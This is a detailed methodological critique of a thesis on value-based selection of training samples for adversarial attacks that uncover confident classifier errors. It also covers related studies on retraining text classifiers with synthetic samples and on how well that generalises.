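Chen's thesis measures how well retraining works but does not compare how many errors each selection rule finds, in either the results or the closing chapters. The retraining results can't substitute for that comparison, because one rule could find more errors than another yet provide worse material for synthetic samples.

In the thesis, Chen had to attack about 5% of the training set, selected by value, to obtain unknown unknowns equal to 1% of it, or roughly one for every five attacks. On test texts, the attack on the baseline classifiers produced an unknown unknown for 40% of the film reviews and 22% of the paraphrase pairs. These figures give no sign that high-value samples yield more unknown unknowns, but they are weak evidence because the classifier had trained on the samples and not on the test texts, and because the 5% figure is an average across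 tasks. The right comparison would have been the same attack on random training samples.

The random condition also differed from the value-based one in ways besides selection, because Chen apparently reused synthetic samples from the earlier study by Lippmann and colleagues. Chen says the email experiment had no random condition because that study had not used the email dataset, which would not have mattered if Chen had been making new random samples. Lippmann and colleagues started from errors on validation data, while value-based selection started from training data. They also attacked a different classifier, which they had trained for ten passes through the data instead of two, and used GPT-3.5 to write the synthetic samples.

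For the film reviews, overlap between the validation and test data could have given random selection an unfair advantage. Lippmann and colleagues took their validation data from half of the official test set. Chen later tested the classifier on the official test set, so some synthetic samples may imitate reviews used in that test. The advantage is probably small, because 500 synthetic samples, at two per error, would come from only about 250 reviews, or 1% of the test set.

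Random selection may also have been at a disadvantage because its synthetic samples targeted the weaknesses of another classifier. In their own test with DeepWordBug, Lippmann and colleagues reduced BERT's unknown unknowns on film reviews by 14% with samples from GPT-3.5, compared with 0.5% in the thesis. Random selection may therefore work better than the thesis results suggest.

Chen reports one result per condition, with a fixed random seed and no confidence intervals. As a rough guide, if two classifiers' errors on the film reviews were independent, the standard deviation of the difference between their error counts would be about 110. The gap of 46 between random selection and the baseline is well below that, and the gap of 173 for the best condition is not much above it. The gap of 426 between random and value-based selection is less likely to be due to chance. For the paraphrases,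 the standard deviation would be about 25, and the gap between the two selection rules is 50, about twice that.

Two classifiers tested on the same texts tend to make some of the same errors, so these calculations probably overstate the uncertainty from the choice of test texts. But they leave out the variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model on the same data with a different seed could change the count by more than some of the differences in the table. Chen leaves repeated runs to future research.

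The evidence is also narrower than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes an evaluation on four tasks, but Chen dropped the question-answering task when its data values failed. Of the other three, only the film-review and paraphrase tasks included random selection.

Chen's thesis appears to be the only direct test of value-based selection. The blind-spot method also appears in a doctoral dissertation from the same university, *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling* (Lippmann, 2026). Neither its summary nor its table of contents mentions data valuation. Its chapter on measuring value is about how much users gain or lose when a system accepts a prediction, rejects it or passes it to a person.

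### An experiment that would isolate selection

A fairer test would attack every training text once, with the same classifier and the same limit on changes. For each text, the investigator would record the number of queries, the number of letters changed and the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label. The investigator could then use these records to score any selection rule. The expected yield of random selection would be the average over the whole training set. This test would take a lot of computation for the film reviews, but it would be more practical for MRPC, which has only 3,668 training pairs.

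The comparison should include the lowest-valued samples, in case unusual texts are at the bottom of the ranking. It should also include the samples on which the classifier is least confident, which are easy to find without computing data values. If attacking high-value samples worked better than attacking random ones but no better than attacking low-confidence ones, the valuation would have been unnecessary.

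The groups need to have similar text lengths and a similar mix of labels. If the high-value reviews were shorter, they could produce more errors just because a limit of 30 letter changes allows a larger share of a short text to be altered. People who do not know which rule chose a text should check that the attack has not changed its true label. The investigator should then group the errors to see how many different weaknesses the texts chosen by each rule revealed.

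The investigator should repeat the valuation and the fine-tuning with several seeds, because the top-ranked texts may change from run to run. The groups also need to be large. With 1,000 texts in each and a yield near 40%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so an advantage of less than about 4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

Retraining would be a separate experiment. Each selection rule would supply the same number of unknown unknowns, and the same language model would turn them into synthetic samples using the same prompts. To test weighting, the investigator could compare the real data values with the same values shuffled among the samples, and with a constant weight equal to their average. If shuffled weights reduced the number of unknown unknowns just as much, the reduction would not depend on which samples were valuable.

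## How much of the training data to attack

After ranking the training samples, an investigator still has to decide how many of the top ones to attack. Chen attacked about 5% of the training set, but that figure resulted from pursuing a different target, and the thesis does not compare it with other percentages.

### Four different shares

Four percentages are easy to confuse:

- The share attacked, a, is the number of training samples attacked divided by the size of the training set.
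- The error share, e, is the number of unknown unknowns found, divided by the same total.
- The added share, s, is the number of synthetic samples added, again divided by the size of the original training set.
- The high-value share, h, is the part of the ranking that the investigator counts as high-value.

The first three are linked. If r is the fraction of attacks that produce an unknown unknown, and the investigator writes k synthetic samples for each one, then

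e = a · r and s = k · e.

Chen set e at 1% and k at 2, which makes s 2%. The share attacked then depended on how often attacks succeeded, and averaged about 5%. For the 25,000 film reviews, that is about 1,250 attacks, 250 unknown unknowns and 500 synthetic samples.

The table uses the same percentages for all four datasets. The attack counts are estimates, because the thesis gives only the average across tasks.

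| Dataset | Training samples | Errors sought (1%) | Attacks (about 5%) | Synthetic samples listed | Added share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 25,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 3,668 | 37 | 183 | 63 | 1.7% |
| Emails | 31,716 | 317 | 1,586 | 625 | 2.0% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 116,000 | 1,160 | 5,800 | 1,160 | 1.0% |

Two synthetic samples per error would have given about 73 for the paraphrases and 2,320 for the questions and answers. Chen doesn't explain either shortfall.

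The thesis gives no number for the high-value share. Chen worked down from the top of the ranking until there were enough errors, so the "highest-valued" samples were the ones reached by then. If attacks had succeeded half as often, the label would have covered 10% of the training set. A stricter confidence threshold would also have increased the share. On the film reviews in the test set, only 35% of the baseline's unknown unknowns at τ = 0.65 were also above 0.9. If the same were true of the training reviews, Chen would have had to attack about 14% of those reviews to find 250 errors above 0.9.

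### Where the 1% came from

Chen took the 1% target from Lippmann and colleagues, who limited each of their two types of hypothesis to 1% of the size of the training set. They say they chose this hyperparameter to balance the amount of computation against effectiveness. They don't report trying other values.

They report that adding 2% was enough to reduce unknown unknowns substantially, and conclude that the method can scale to large datasets. That may be right, but every result comes from adding the same percentage. Adding 0.5% might have worked as well, and 5% might have worked much better.

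Lippmann and colleagues set the target by the size of the training data but looked for errors in the validation data, so the amount of searching required also varied widely between tasks. If each pair of hypotheses required one error, they needed 250 errors from 12,500 validation reviews (2%), about 37 from 408 pairs for the paraphrases (9%), and about 1,047 from 5,463 for the questions and answers (19%).

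There is little reason for the target to grow in proportion to the training set. If a collection of film reviews doubled in size by adding similar reviews, a proportional target would require twice as many errors, but the number of blind spots probably wouldn't double. The number of errors needed to notice each kind of blind spot matters more. Suppose sarcasm accounts for 3% of a classifier's unknown unknowns. A random sample of 37 errors has a 68% chance of including at least one sarcastic review, while a sample of 250 is almost certain to include one. About 100 errors would give a 95% chance, whether the training set had 4,000 samples or 400,000.

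### Removing the highest-valued samples

The thesis varies a share of the ranking in only one place, the removal test Chen used to check the data values. If the values are informative, removing the highest-valued samples first should lower accuracy sooner than removing the lowest-valued ones first.

It did on three of the four datasets. The table shows what share of the samples Chen could remove, starting from the top of the ranking, before accuracy began to fall. Each training set already included synthetic samples, and the result depended on how Chen had selected the errors they were based on.

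| Dataset | With synthetic samples from random selection | With synthetic samples from value-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 28% | 28% |
| Paraphrases | 22% | 9% |
| Emails | 15% | 9% |

The 15% figure for emails is puzzling because the thesis says elsewhere that the email dataset had no synthetic samples from random selection. In the email results, accuracy also dipped after 5% of the samples were removed, then recovered at 15%. This apparently happened when the lowest-valued emails were removed first, and Chen could not find the cause.

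The test showed no such difference on the fourth dataset, QNLI, so Chen dropped that dataset. A removal test is useful here because if a ranking is unrelated to accuracy, there is no reason to prefer its top 5% to a random 5%.

In the paraphrase task, accuracy held until about 800 pairs were removed when the 63 synthetic samples came from random selection, but began to fall after about 330 when they came from value-based selection. Chen suggests that the randomly selected samples may have made the classifier more robust to losing data, or that the value-based samples may have changed the ranking so that important pairs were nearer the top. The difference could also be due to chance, because data values varied between runs with identical settings.

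Accuracy falls when the training set runs out of substitutes for the samples removed. Suppose the ten highest-valued reviews are all sarcastic and nearly identical, and one is enough to teach the classifier about sarcasm. Removing the first nine doesn't affect accuracy, but removing the tenth lowers it, even though the tenth has the lowest value of the group. Because the turning point depends on everything removed before it, it is weak evidence about the sample removed there. The turning point at 28% of film reviews therefore doesn't show that the top 28% are high-value and the rest are not.

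Chen also calculated the values for these tests after adding the synthetic samples. The thesis has no removal curves for the earlier values, which Chen used to choose the film reviews, sentence pairs and emails to attack. If the earlier rankings behaved similarly, an attack on the top 5% stopped well before any of the turning points. The 1,250 film reviews attacked would then have been among about 7,000 that Chen could have removed without making the classifier less accurate.

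Even a reliable removal curve would not determine the best share to attack, because removing a review tests whether the classifier needs it for ordinary accuracy, not whether a few misspellings in it would lead to a confident error. Accuracy could begin to fall at 28% whether the yield of attacks was highest in the first 2% of the ranking, constant throughout, or highest at the bottom.

### Evidence from choosing training data

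Studies of how to choose training data for text models vary the share of data much more carefully, but they measure accuracy rather than confident errors, so they are only indirect evidence.

In *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) ranked the training data for a small version of BERT by five scores. The task, from the SNLI dataset, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed increasing shares of the data according to each score and retrained the model. They also tried removing the same shares at random, a comparison missing from the thesis. Only one score beat random removal without tuning, and after tuning the results depended on how much data they removed.

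| Score | What it measures | Where it did better than random removal |
|---|---|---|
| PVI | How much usable information a text gives the model about its label | At most the first 5–10% removed |
| EL2N | How far the prediction is from the correct label | Up to 25% |
| TracIn | How strongly a sample affects the model's prediction on itself | Up to about 30% |
| Forgetting score | How often a prediction goes from right to wrong during training | Consistently, including at 45% |
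| Variance of gradients | How much the model's sensitivity to its input varies | Mainly above 10%, including at 45% |

A ranking can therefore be useful over one range and worse than chance over another, and the range differs between scores on the same data. EL2N did worse than random removal once more than 25% of the data was removed, while the variance of gradients did better than random only after more than about 10% was removed. Chen used none of these scores, so the table doesn't give a percentage for value-based selection, but it is a reason not to assume that a ranking tested at one percentage will work at another.

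Even the highest-ranked examples depend on which score is used. EL2N and TracIn are both meant to identify difficult examples, but Anand and colleagues found a similarity of 0.37 between the hardest 5% according to each. They divided the number of examples in both groups by the number in at least one, so a similarity of 0.37 means that each group shared about 54% of its examples with the other. Switching from one score to the other would therefore replace nearly half of the targets.

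In the same study, removing 45% of the data, selected by variance of gradients, lowered accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.0%. Anand and colleagues removed roughly half of the training data for a Japanese-language voice assistant and found no statistically significant increase in errors in a live test. Given these results, it is unremarkable that a film-review classifier keeps its accuracy after losing 28% of its data. Only a curve for random removal could show how much of that result was due to the ranking.

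Attacks can also help choose which texts to label. In *Active Sentence Learning by Adversarial Uncertainty Sampling in Discrete Space*, Ru, Feng and colleagues (2020) started from labelled sentences and altered BERT's internal representation of each one until it reached the decision boundary. They then looked for real unlabelled sentences with similar representations, had the most uncertain ones labelled and continued training. The table compares the version of this method that uses the DeepFool attack with labelling random sentences. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and MRPC is the paraphrase dataset from the thesis. Each accuracy is an average of five runs.

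| Share labelled | SST-2, random | SST-2, attack-guided | MRPC, random | MRPC, attack-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87.78% | 88.74% | 67.33% | 67.92% |
| 4% | 89.85% | 90.06% | 68.31% | 68.88% |
| 6% | 89.85% | 89.84% | 68.56% | 69.68% |
| 8% | 89.69% | 90.74% | 70.06% | 71.69% |
| 10% | 90.26% | 91.58% | 71.15% | 71.55% |

With random labelling, increasing the share from 2% to 4% raised accuracy on the film sentences by 2.1 points, and going from 4% to 10% added only 0.4. On the paraphrases (MRPC), accuracy was still rising steadily at 10%. MRPC is much smaller, so 10% of it is only a few hundred pairs, which is another reason to think in numbers of samples rather than percentages.

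The advantage of attack-guided labelling has no clear peak. On the film sentences it was 1.0 point at 2%, zero at 6% and 1.3 points at 10%. On the paraphrases it was largest at 8%, but the results of random labelling varied between runs by about 2 points there, which is more than the advantage. Ru and colleagues varied how many texts were labelled and used attacks only to find those texts, so their curves cannot show how the number of confident errors grows with the number of attacks.

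### The missing yield curve

A limited search, mainly of Delft theses, found no study that varied the share of training samples attacked and reported how many unknown unknowns resulted. Chen attacked the samples in order of value, so the attack records could show how the yield changed over the first 5%, but the thesis gives only the average.

The shape of that curve decides whether the ranking is worth having. Let q be a sample's position in the ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom, and let r(q) be the probability that attacking it produces an unknown unknown. After attacking a share a of N training samples, the expected numbers of errors are

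value-based selection: N · ∫₀ᵃ r(q) dq,

random selection: N · a · r̄,

where r̄ is the average of r over the whole training set. Value-based selection gains on random selection as long as r(a) is above r̄, and loses ground after that. At a = 1 both have attacked everything, so neither is ahead.

In an invented case with 25,000 reviews, the yield falls steadily from 30% at the top of the ranking to 10% at the bottom, averaging 20%. Attacking the top 5% would produce about 369 unknown unknowns, compared with 250 from a random 5%. An investigator who wanted only 250 could stop after about 840 attacks, about 410 fewer than with random selection.

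At roughly 200 queries per review, 410 attacks take about 82,000 passes through the classifier. The valuation also requires computation, including one pass through BERT for each of the 25,000 reviews to compute the embeddings, and then 2,000 iterations with the simple classifier. In this case the ranking would probably save more computation than the valuation uses. If the yield were 20% at every position in the ranking, the valuation would add computation without reducing the number of attacks needed.

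### Deciding when to stop

DeepWordBug needs about 200 queries to attack a film review, but Lippmann and colleagues found that it needed only 57 to attack a pair of sentences. At those rates, 1,250 attacks on film reviews would take about 250,000 queries, or 1,000 for each of the 250 errors. The paraphrase target would take about 10,000 queries, or 280 per error.

A language model can write synthetic samples cheaply. Lippmann and colleagues paid $46 for hypotheses and samples from GPT-3.5, compared with $1,072 for an equivalent number from 168 people at $12 an hour. A person still has to check that each altered text has kept its true label, and this can easily become the largest expense.

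The benefit is harder to measure. Counting every unknown unknown would reward an investigator for finding the same weakness repeatedly, which coverage utility was meant to prevent. A simpler approach is to attack the samples in batches, group the errors that remain after the label check, and count the new kinds in each batch.

The figures in this example are invented. An investigator attacks 250 film reviews at a time, or 1% of the training set, starting at the top of the ranking. Each batch takes 50,000 queries, which cost $5. A person checks each unknown unknown, which costs 50 cents.

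| Batch | Share attacked so far | Unknown unknowns | Label survived | New kinds of error | Cost of batch | Cost per new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55 | 53 | 8 | $32.50 | $4.06 |
| 2 | 2% | 48 | 47 | 4 | $29.00 | $7.25 |
| 3 | 3% | 52 | 50 | 2 | $31.00 | $15.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 45 | 44 | 1 | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 50 | 48 | 0 | $30.00 | – |

The yield of unknown unknowns hardly changes, so a rule based on it would give no reason to stop. New kinds of error become rare much sooner. If each new kind is worth $20 to the investigator, the first three batches are worth their cost but the last two are not. Continuing until unknown unknowns reached 1% of the training set, as Chen did, would cost another $57.50 and find one more kind.

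The investigator has to decide before seeing the next batch. A formula named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing can help. It estimates the probability that the next error will be of a new kind as f₁/n, where n is the number of errors so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If a new kind is worth V, and the next batch should produce m errors at a cost of C, the investigator should stop when

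V · m · f₁/n < C.

After three batches, 150 errors remain after the label check. Suppose 3 of the 14 kinds have appeared only once. The probability that the next error is of a new kind is 3/150, or 2%, so a batch of 48 errors should reveal about one new kind. That is worth about $19, less than the roughly $30 the batch would cost, so the investigator stops at 3% of the training data.

Checking fewer labels would make it worth attacking more of the training data. If a person checked a random 20 errors from each batch, the cost would fall to $15 and the fourth batch would be worth running. The best share would then be 4%, with the same classifier, ranking and attack. However, an unchecked error whose true label had changed could be mistaken for a new kind of error.

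The formula assumes that errors arrive in random order, but they don't when the investigator works down a ranking. Lower-ranked reviews might contain kinds of error that don't occur near the top, and the estimate would miss them. Ru and colleagues faced a similar difficulty and mixed random texts into each selection to keep their search from staying in one small region. An investigator could do the same by drawing 50 of every 250 reviews at random from the rest of the training set. If new kinds of error kept appearing in the random reviews after they had stopped appearing in the high-value ones, it would be time to drop the ranking and choose all further reviews at random.

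When the search stops also depends on how finely the investigator groups the errors. If all misspellings count as one kind of weakness, an attack like DeepWordBug may find only that kind, and the search would end after the first batch. If each misspelt word counts as a separate kind, almost every error is new, so the search would never end. The investigator should therefore fix the grouping rule, the value of a new kind and the batch size before the first attack, because changing any of them later could justify stopping almost anywhere.

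## Whether the errors found predict or prevent new ones

The list of errors an investigator finds covers only a tiny share of the texts the classifier will process, however many training samples are attacked. The list is useful if it helps predict other errors, by showing which kinds of text the classifier is likely to get wrong, or if retraining on it prevents them. Suppose an investigator finds confident errors by misspelling words in film reviews, then retrains the classifier on them. The retrained classifier can be tested on four kinds of new text.

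| Generalisation to | Test texts | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Other samples, same attack | Other film reviews, misspelt by the same program | The classifier has learned more than the particular reviews it saw |
| Other attacks | Other film reviews, with synonyms swapped in | It has learned about more than misspelling |
| Natural errors | Other film reviews that nobody has altered | It is better at its ordinary job |
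| Another source | Book reviews or forum posts | The improvement survives a change in the kind of text |

A classifier could improve greatly on misspelt reviews just by learning to read misspellings, without improving on ordinary sarcastic ones. Most published evidence on text concerns the same attack on other samples.

Even there, a lower count of unknown unknowns can mean different things. The number that an attack produces is

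U = C · f · h,

where C is the number of texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, f is the fraction of those on which the attack succeeds, and h is the fraction of the resulting errors with confidence of at least τ. Retraining prevents errors if it lowers f. If it lowers h, the classifier makes the same errors with less confidence, which helps only if someone checks doubtful predictions. If it lowers C, the classifier has become worse on unaltered text.

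### Explaining an error in words

Chen took the idea of hypotheses and synthetic samples from Lippmann and colleagues, who had both people and GPT-3.5 write them. They call the first hypothesis about an error an abstraction, because it should also cover similar errors. The second, an extrapolation, proposes a different weakness on the same topic. Each hypothesis adds one labelled text to the training set.

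Extrapolation is meant to find blind spots that the search has missed, but the published examples vary in how far they go. After an attack replaced "sad" with "dejected", the hypothesis was that the classifier would also make errors on "despairing", which is another uncommon word for sadness and hardly counts as a new blind spot. GPT-3.5 went further with a film review in which "thoughtless" had replaced "haphazard". It suggested that the word "hypocrite" might cause errors, then wrote about an invented film whose hero preaches loyalty and betrays his friends.

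That guess may be wrong. The study does not report how many synthetic samples the classifier would have mislabelled before retraining, so it may have learned nothing from some of them. The study also does not test abstraction and extrapolation separately, so the improvement could have come entirely from samples about blind spots the attack had already found.

Whoever wrote a sample also chose its label, and the study describes no independent check of the labels. This matters for texts like the one about the hypocrite, which describes a character and gives little indication of whether the film is good. Automatic filters removed very short entries and any text too unlike the training data. The second filter keeps out nonsense, but it could also remove the samples most relevant to blind spots in regions with no training data.

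For comparison, the researchers retrained the classifiers on the unknown unknowns themselves, with correct labels. This relabelling baseline, adapted from the method of Han and colleagues, uses no hypotheses. The researchers added the same amount of text in both cases.

### Other texts under the same attack

The table gives the number of unknown unknowns on test texts after an attack, with τ at 0.65.

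| Task | Classifier | Attack | Before retraining | Relabelling | Samples from GPT-3.5 | Samples from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | BERT | TextFooler | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| Paraphrases | BERT | DeepWordBug | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
| Paraphrases | Llama 2 | TextFooler | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| Paraphrases | Llama 2 | DeepWordBug | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
| Film reviews | BERT | TextFooler | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
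| Film reviews | BERT | DeepWordBug | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| Film reviews | Llama 2 | TextFooler | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| Film reviews | Llama 2 | DeepWordBug | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
| Question answering | BERT | TextFooler | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| Question answering | BERT | DeepWordBug | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| Question answering | Llama 2 | TextFooler | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
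| Question answering | Llama 2 | DeepWordBug | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

The average reduction across the twelve rows is 23.43% with samples from GPT-3.5, 21.68% with samples from people and about 8% with relabelling. The 2025 paper gives the first two figures in its results section, but its introduction still has the figures from Lippmann and colleagues' 2024 version, which are 22.37% for language models, 15.78% for people and 19.08% overall. Those older figures do not match the table, whose rows average 22.6% overall.

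The correction weakens one of the paper's claims. The older figures suggest that language models are clearly better than people at this job, but in the newer figures the two differ by less than 2 points. GPT-3.5 did better in seven rows and people in five. People did better in every paraphrase row, and GPT-3.5 did better in every question-answering row, where several participants had misunderstood the task. In one question-answering row, the samples from people increased the number of unknown unknowns by 5%.

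The method does better in the comparison with relabelling, where GPT-3.5's samples win in all twelve rows. Explaining errors and writing new texts therefore seems to help the classifier more than training on the errors alone. However, some of the gain could come from adding any fresh text to the training set. A control using the same number of texts written by GPT-3.5 without any hypothesis would have helped test this.

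Splitting the counts into C, f and h shows that the same main result can have different causes. Both examples below use DeepWordBug and samples from GPT-3.5. The values of f come from the published accuracies before and after the attack, because the paper's reported success rates do not match them.

| Classifier and task | | Correct before attack (C) | Attack succeeds (f) | Errors that are confident (h) | Unknown unknowns |
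|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | Original | 11,925 | 90% | 16% | 1,682 |
| | Retrained | about 11,800 | 77% | 16% | 1,448 |
| Llama 2, paraphrases | Original | 1,564 | 82% | 23% | 293 |
| | Retrained | 1,548 | 84% | 13% | 164 |

Retraining made BERT harder to fool but didn't change how often its errors were confident. Llama 2 became slightly easier to fool, and its confident errors fell by 44% only because it was less confident when wrong. The average across the twelve rows is closer to Llama 2's pattern, with GPT-3.5's samples reducing the number of errors the attacks caused by about 4% and the number of confident errors by 23%. Most of the reduction in confident errors therefore came from errors falling below the confidence threshold rather than disappearing.

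Lippmann and colleagues found that confidence in wrong predictions had fallen and concluded that the classifiers were better calibrated. But calibration also depends on the correct predictions, and the paper reports neither their confidence nor the expected calibration error. The summary of Lippmann's 2026 dissertation, which includes this research, makes the weaker claim that the method maintains calibration.

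The size of the effect may not replicate in another laboratory either. When Chen attacked a BERT classifier for film reviews with DeepWordBug, 40% of the test reviews became unknown unknowns, compared with 13% in the study by Lippmann and colleagues. Both studies nominally used the same model, attack, dataset and threshold. Chen trained for fewer passes through the data, which would normally make a classifier less confident, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

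### When the blind spot is known

Nobody knew where the real blind spots were in those experiments, so Lippmann and colleagues ran a smaller test in which they created the blind spots themselves. They chose 600 positive and 600 negative words from published lists and removed film reviews containing those words from the training set. They trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the remaining reviews. It had no pretraining, so those reviews were its only source of information.

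The researchers wrote hypotheses describing exactly what was missing, and a language model turned these into synthetic samples. TextFooler supplied the attack.

| Reviews removed | Reviews left | Unknown unknowns before | Unknown unknowns after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |
| Random reviews | 2,500 | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Those with the positive words | 2,439 | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
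| Those with the negative words | 3,138 | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Those with half of each list | 2,438 | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |

The random removal is a good control because it shows the effect of having little training data without a systematic gap. Networks with a planted gap had more unknown unknowns to begin with and lost a larger share of them. This supports the idea that unknown unknowns reflect gaps in the training data, and that samples aimed at a gap reduce them.

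However, the network trained on all 25,000 reviews also lost 55% of its unknown unknowns, although nobody had planted a gap in its data. Either the synthetic samples happened to cover a natural blind spot, or they had a general effect that did not depend on the diagnosis. The paper does not explain which hypotheses the researchers used for this network.

The drop in confident errors after retraining could partly reflect a general loss of confidence. TextFooler fooled the retrained networks about as easily as before, with its success rate changing by no more than 2 percentage points for any of them, but the networks were less often confident in the wrong label.

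The test also left out the hardest step, which is working out from the errors which reviews are missing. The people writing the hypotheses already knew this, so their success doesn't show whether someone could have worked it out. A stricter test would give only the attacked texts to people who did not know which words the researchers had removed, and count how often they identified what was missing.

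### Other attacks and other classifiers

Lippmann and colleagues got reductions with both TextFooler, which swaps words, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. They conclude that the approach does not depend on the type of attack. That is a fair claim about the procedure, but the results don't show that retraining on errors from one attack helps against the other. Lippmann and colleagues apparently tested each retrained classifier only against the attack that had supplied its errors.

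The investigator could test transfer without new training by running each attack on the classifier retrained for the other attack, as in this invented example.

| Errors used for retraining | Unknown unknowns after misspelling | Unknown unknowns after synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| From misspelling | 700 | 950 |
| From synonym swaps | 900 | 750 |

Under the synonym attack, retraining on synonym errors removes 250 unknown unknowns, while retraining on misspellings removes 50, a fifth as many. Under the misspelling attack, retraining on misspellings removes 300, while retraining on synonym errors removes 100, a third as many.

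The evidence gives little reason to expect much transfer from one attack to another. Raina and Gales found almost no agreement between two word-replacement attacks about which texts were easy to change. Their method for predicting easy targets also lost its advantage when they switched attacks. A misspelling attack has even less in common with a synonym attack, because it mostly tests how the classifier handles fragments of words.

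Synthetic samples might transfer better than relabelled errors. A person who sees "supreb" might conclude that the classifier relies too heavily on one word of praise, and write a correctly spelt review that expresses approval in other ways. That review could help against both attacks. If the person instead concludes that the classifier mishandles misspellings, the new review will contain more of them and will probably help against only one attack. Publishing the hypotheses with a cross-test like the one above would show which conclusion was more common and whether it mattered.

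An error may also carry over from one classifier to another. The best recent evidence concerns images. In 2026, Yu, Zou and colleagues, in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, described a way to create pictures that a classifier gets wrong, without starting from an existing picture. Their image generator builds up a picture of a named category, such as a cat, in many small steps. At each step they push the picture x towards a higher value of

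S = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · sim(x, y),

where f is now the classifier under attack and y is the category. The loss ℓ is large when the classifier fails to recognise the category, sim measures how well the picture matches the category's name, and λ sets the weight of the match. Without that second term, the generator could raise the loss by drawing a tiger and calling it a cat, which is the image version of an attack that changes the true label.

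Yu and colleagues created pictures to fool a classifier called ResNet-50 and then showed them to three others.

| Image collection | Error rate of ResNet-50 | Error rates of the other three classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 61.0–62.5% |
| ImageNet | 71.5% | 39.0–42.6% |

Many of the errors therefore carried over, which suggests that the classifiers share weaknesses. These rates could be inflated, though, because every classifier makes some errors on ordinary pictures, and any generated picture that actually shows the wrong animal would count as an error for all of them.

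Transfer between classifiers matters for text because firms replace their models. If a text classifier's errors transferred as well as these did, a collection of them would still be useful after the classifier was replaced. Transfer also affects how to interpret Chen's comparison of selection rules, because the random condition apparently used synthetic samples based on another classifier's errors. The more those errors transfer, the less this put the random condition at a disadvantage.

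### Errors on text that nobody has altered

A firm whose customers do not deliberately misspell things will care mainly about natural errors. An attack could help find these even if the altered texts are unrealistic, because a prediction that flips after a tiny change may already have been unreliable.

Bennette and colleagues apply this idea to photographs in a method called adversarial distance search. An input's adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction. The method selects confident predictions with an unusually small distance and sends the unaltered inputs to an oracle. Every error it finds is a natural one, because the attack is used only to choose which inputs to check.

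Any test of whether ease of attack predicts errors has to account for confidence, because predictions near the decision boundary tend to be both low in confidence and easy to flip. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which 10 are wrong. If ease of attack carried no further information, the 50 predictions that are easiest to flip should contain about 5 of the errors. If they contain 8, their standardized discovery ratio (errors found divided by errors expected) is 1.6 and that of the other 50 is 0.4, so ease of attack has predicted natural errors that the confidence score did not predict.

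Bennette and colleagues found such an effect in photographs, where this search clearly beat the older searches even after calibration. This is the strongest evidence that attacks can help find errors on unaltered inputs.

This distance measure may not extend to text. A program can change a photograph by arbitrarily small amounts, so distance is fine-grained for images. But the smallest possible change to a sentence is one letter or one word, so many sentences will have the same distance. Raina and Gales also found that attacks disagree, so a review could have a small distance under one attack and a large one under another.

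The records from the text experiments cannot show whether the distance predicts natural errors, because TextAttack skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong. To test this on text, an investigator would have to attack every prediction without checking whether it was right, and count any change from the predicted label as a success. The texts should also come from outside the training set, because a classifier makes few errors on its training texts.

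Lippmann and colleagues say that their method also applies to natural unknown unknowns and that the attacks are optional. But every count of unknown unknowns in their main results comes from attacked text, so accuracy is the only evidence on whether retraining prevents errors on unaltered text. Accuracy fell in at least 21 of the 24 comparisons between an original classifier and one retrained on synthetic samples, by an average of about half a percentage point.

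A fall of that size could easily be chance in any single comparison. The original classifier's accuracy on unaltered text should not depend on which attack comes afterwards, yet the two published values for the same task and model differ by up to 0.64 points. The consistency of the falls is harder to attribute to chance, although the comparisons share baselines and so are not independent. Retraining did not reduce the total number of natural errors, but it may have made some of them less confident.

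In Attenberg and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on errors that paid workers had found did badly on errors from ordinary sampling, which is another reason for caution. Training on errors found by attacks could easily have the same result, since DeepWordBug's errors all involve misspellings and most natural errors presumably don't. More encouragingly, Yu and colleagues report that image classifiers generalised better after training on generated pictures that clearly belonged to their category, which again makes the correct label essential.

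### From emails to phone messages

Chen's spam experiment is the only test of value-based selection on text from another source. Chen trained the classifier on emails and tested it on 5,574 phone messages. The counts below are of unknown unknowns after an attack with DeepWordBug. Chen gives no count at 0.9 for value-based selection without weighting.

| Training condition | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Unknown unknowns at 0.65 | Unknown unknowns at 0.9 |
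|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 37.1% | 5.3% | 1,684 | 1,194 |
| Original emails, weighted | 34.3% | 6.3% | 1,425 | 942 |
| Value-based selection | 34.2% | 4.9% | 1,509 | – |
| Value-based selection, weighted | 32.2% | 3.4% | 1,446 | 804 |

On these counts, value-based selection reduced unknown unknowns by 10%, weighting by 15% and the two together by 14%. At the higher threshold, weighting alone reduced them by 21% and the two together by 33%, the largest reduction in the thesis.

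Accuracy on unaltered messages fell in every retrained condition, however, so these counts need the same correction as those for the paraphrases.

| Training condition | Correct before the attack | Unknown unknowns per 100 correct, at 0.65 | Unknown unknowns per 100 correct, at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 2,068 | 81.4 | 57.7 |
| Original emails, weighted | 1,912 | 74.5 | 49.3 |
| Value-based selection | 1,906 | 79.2 | – |
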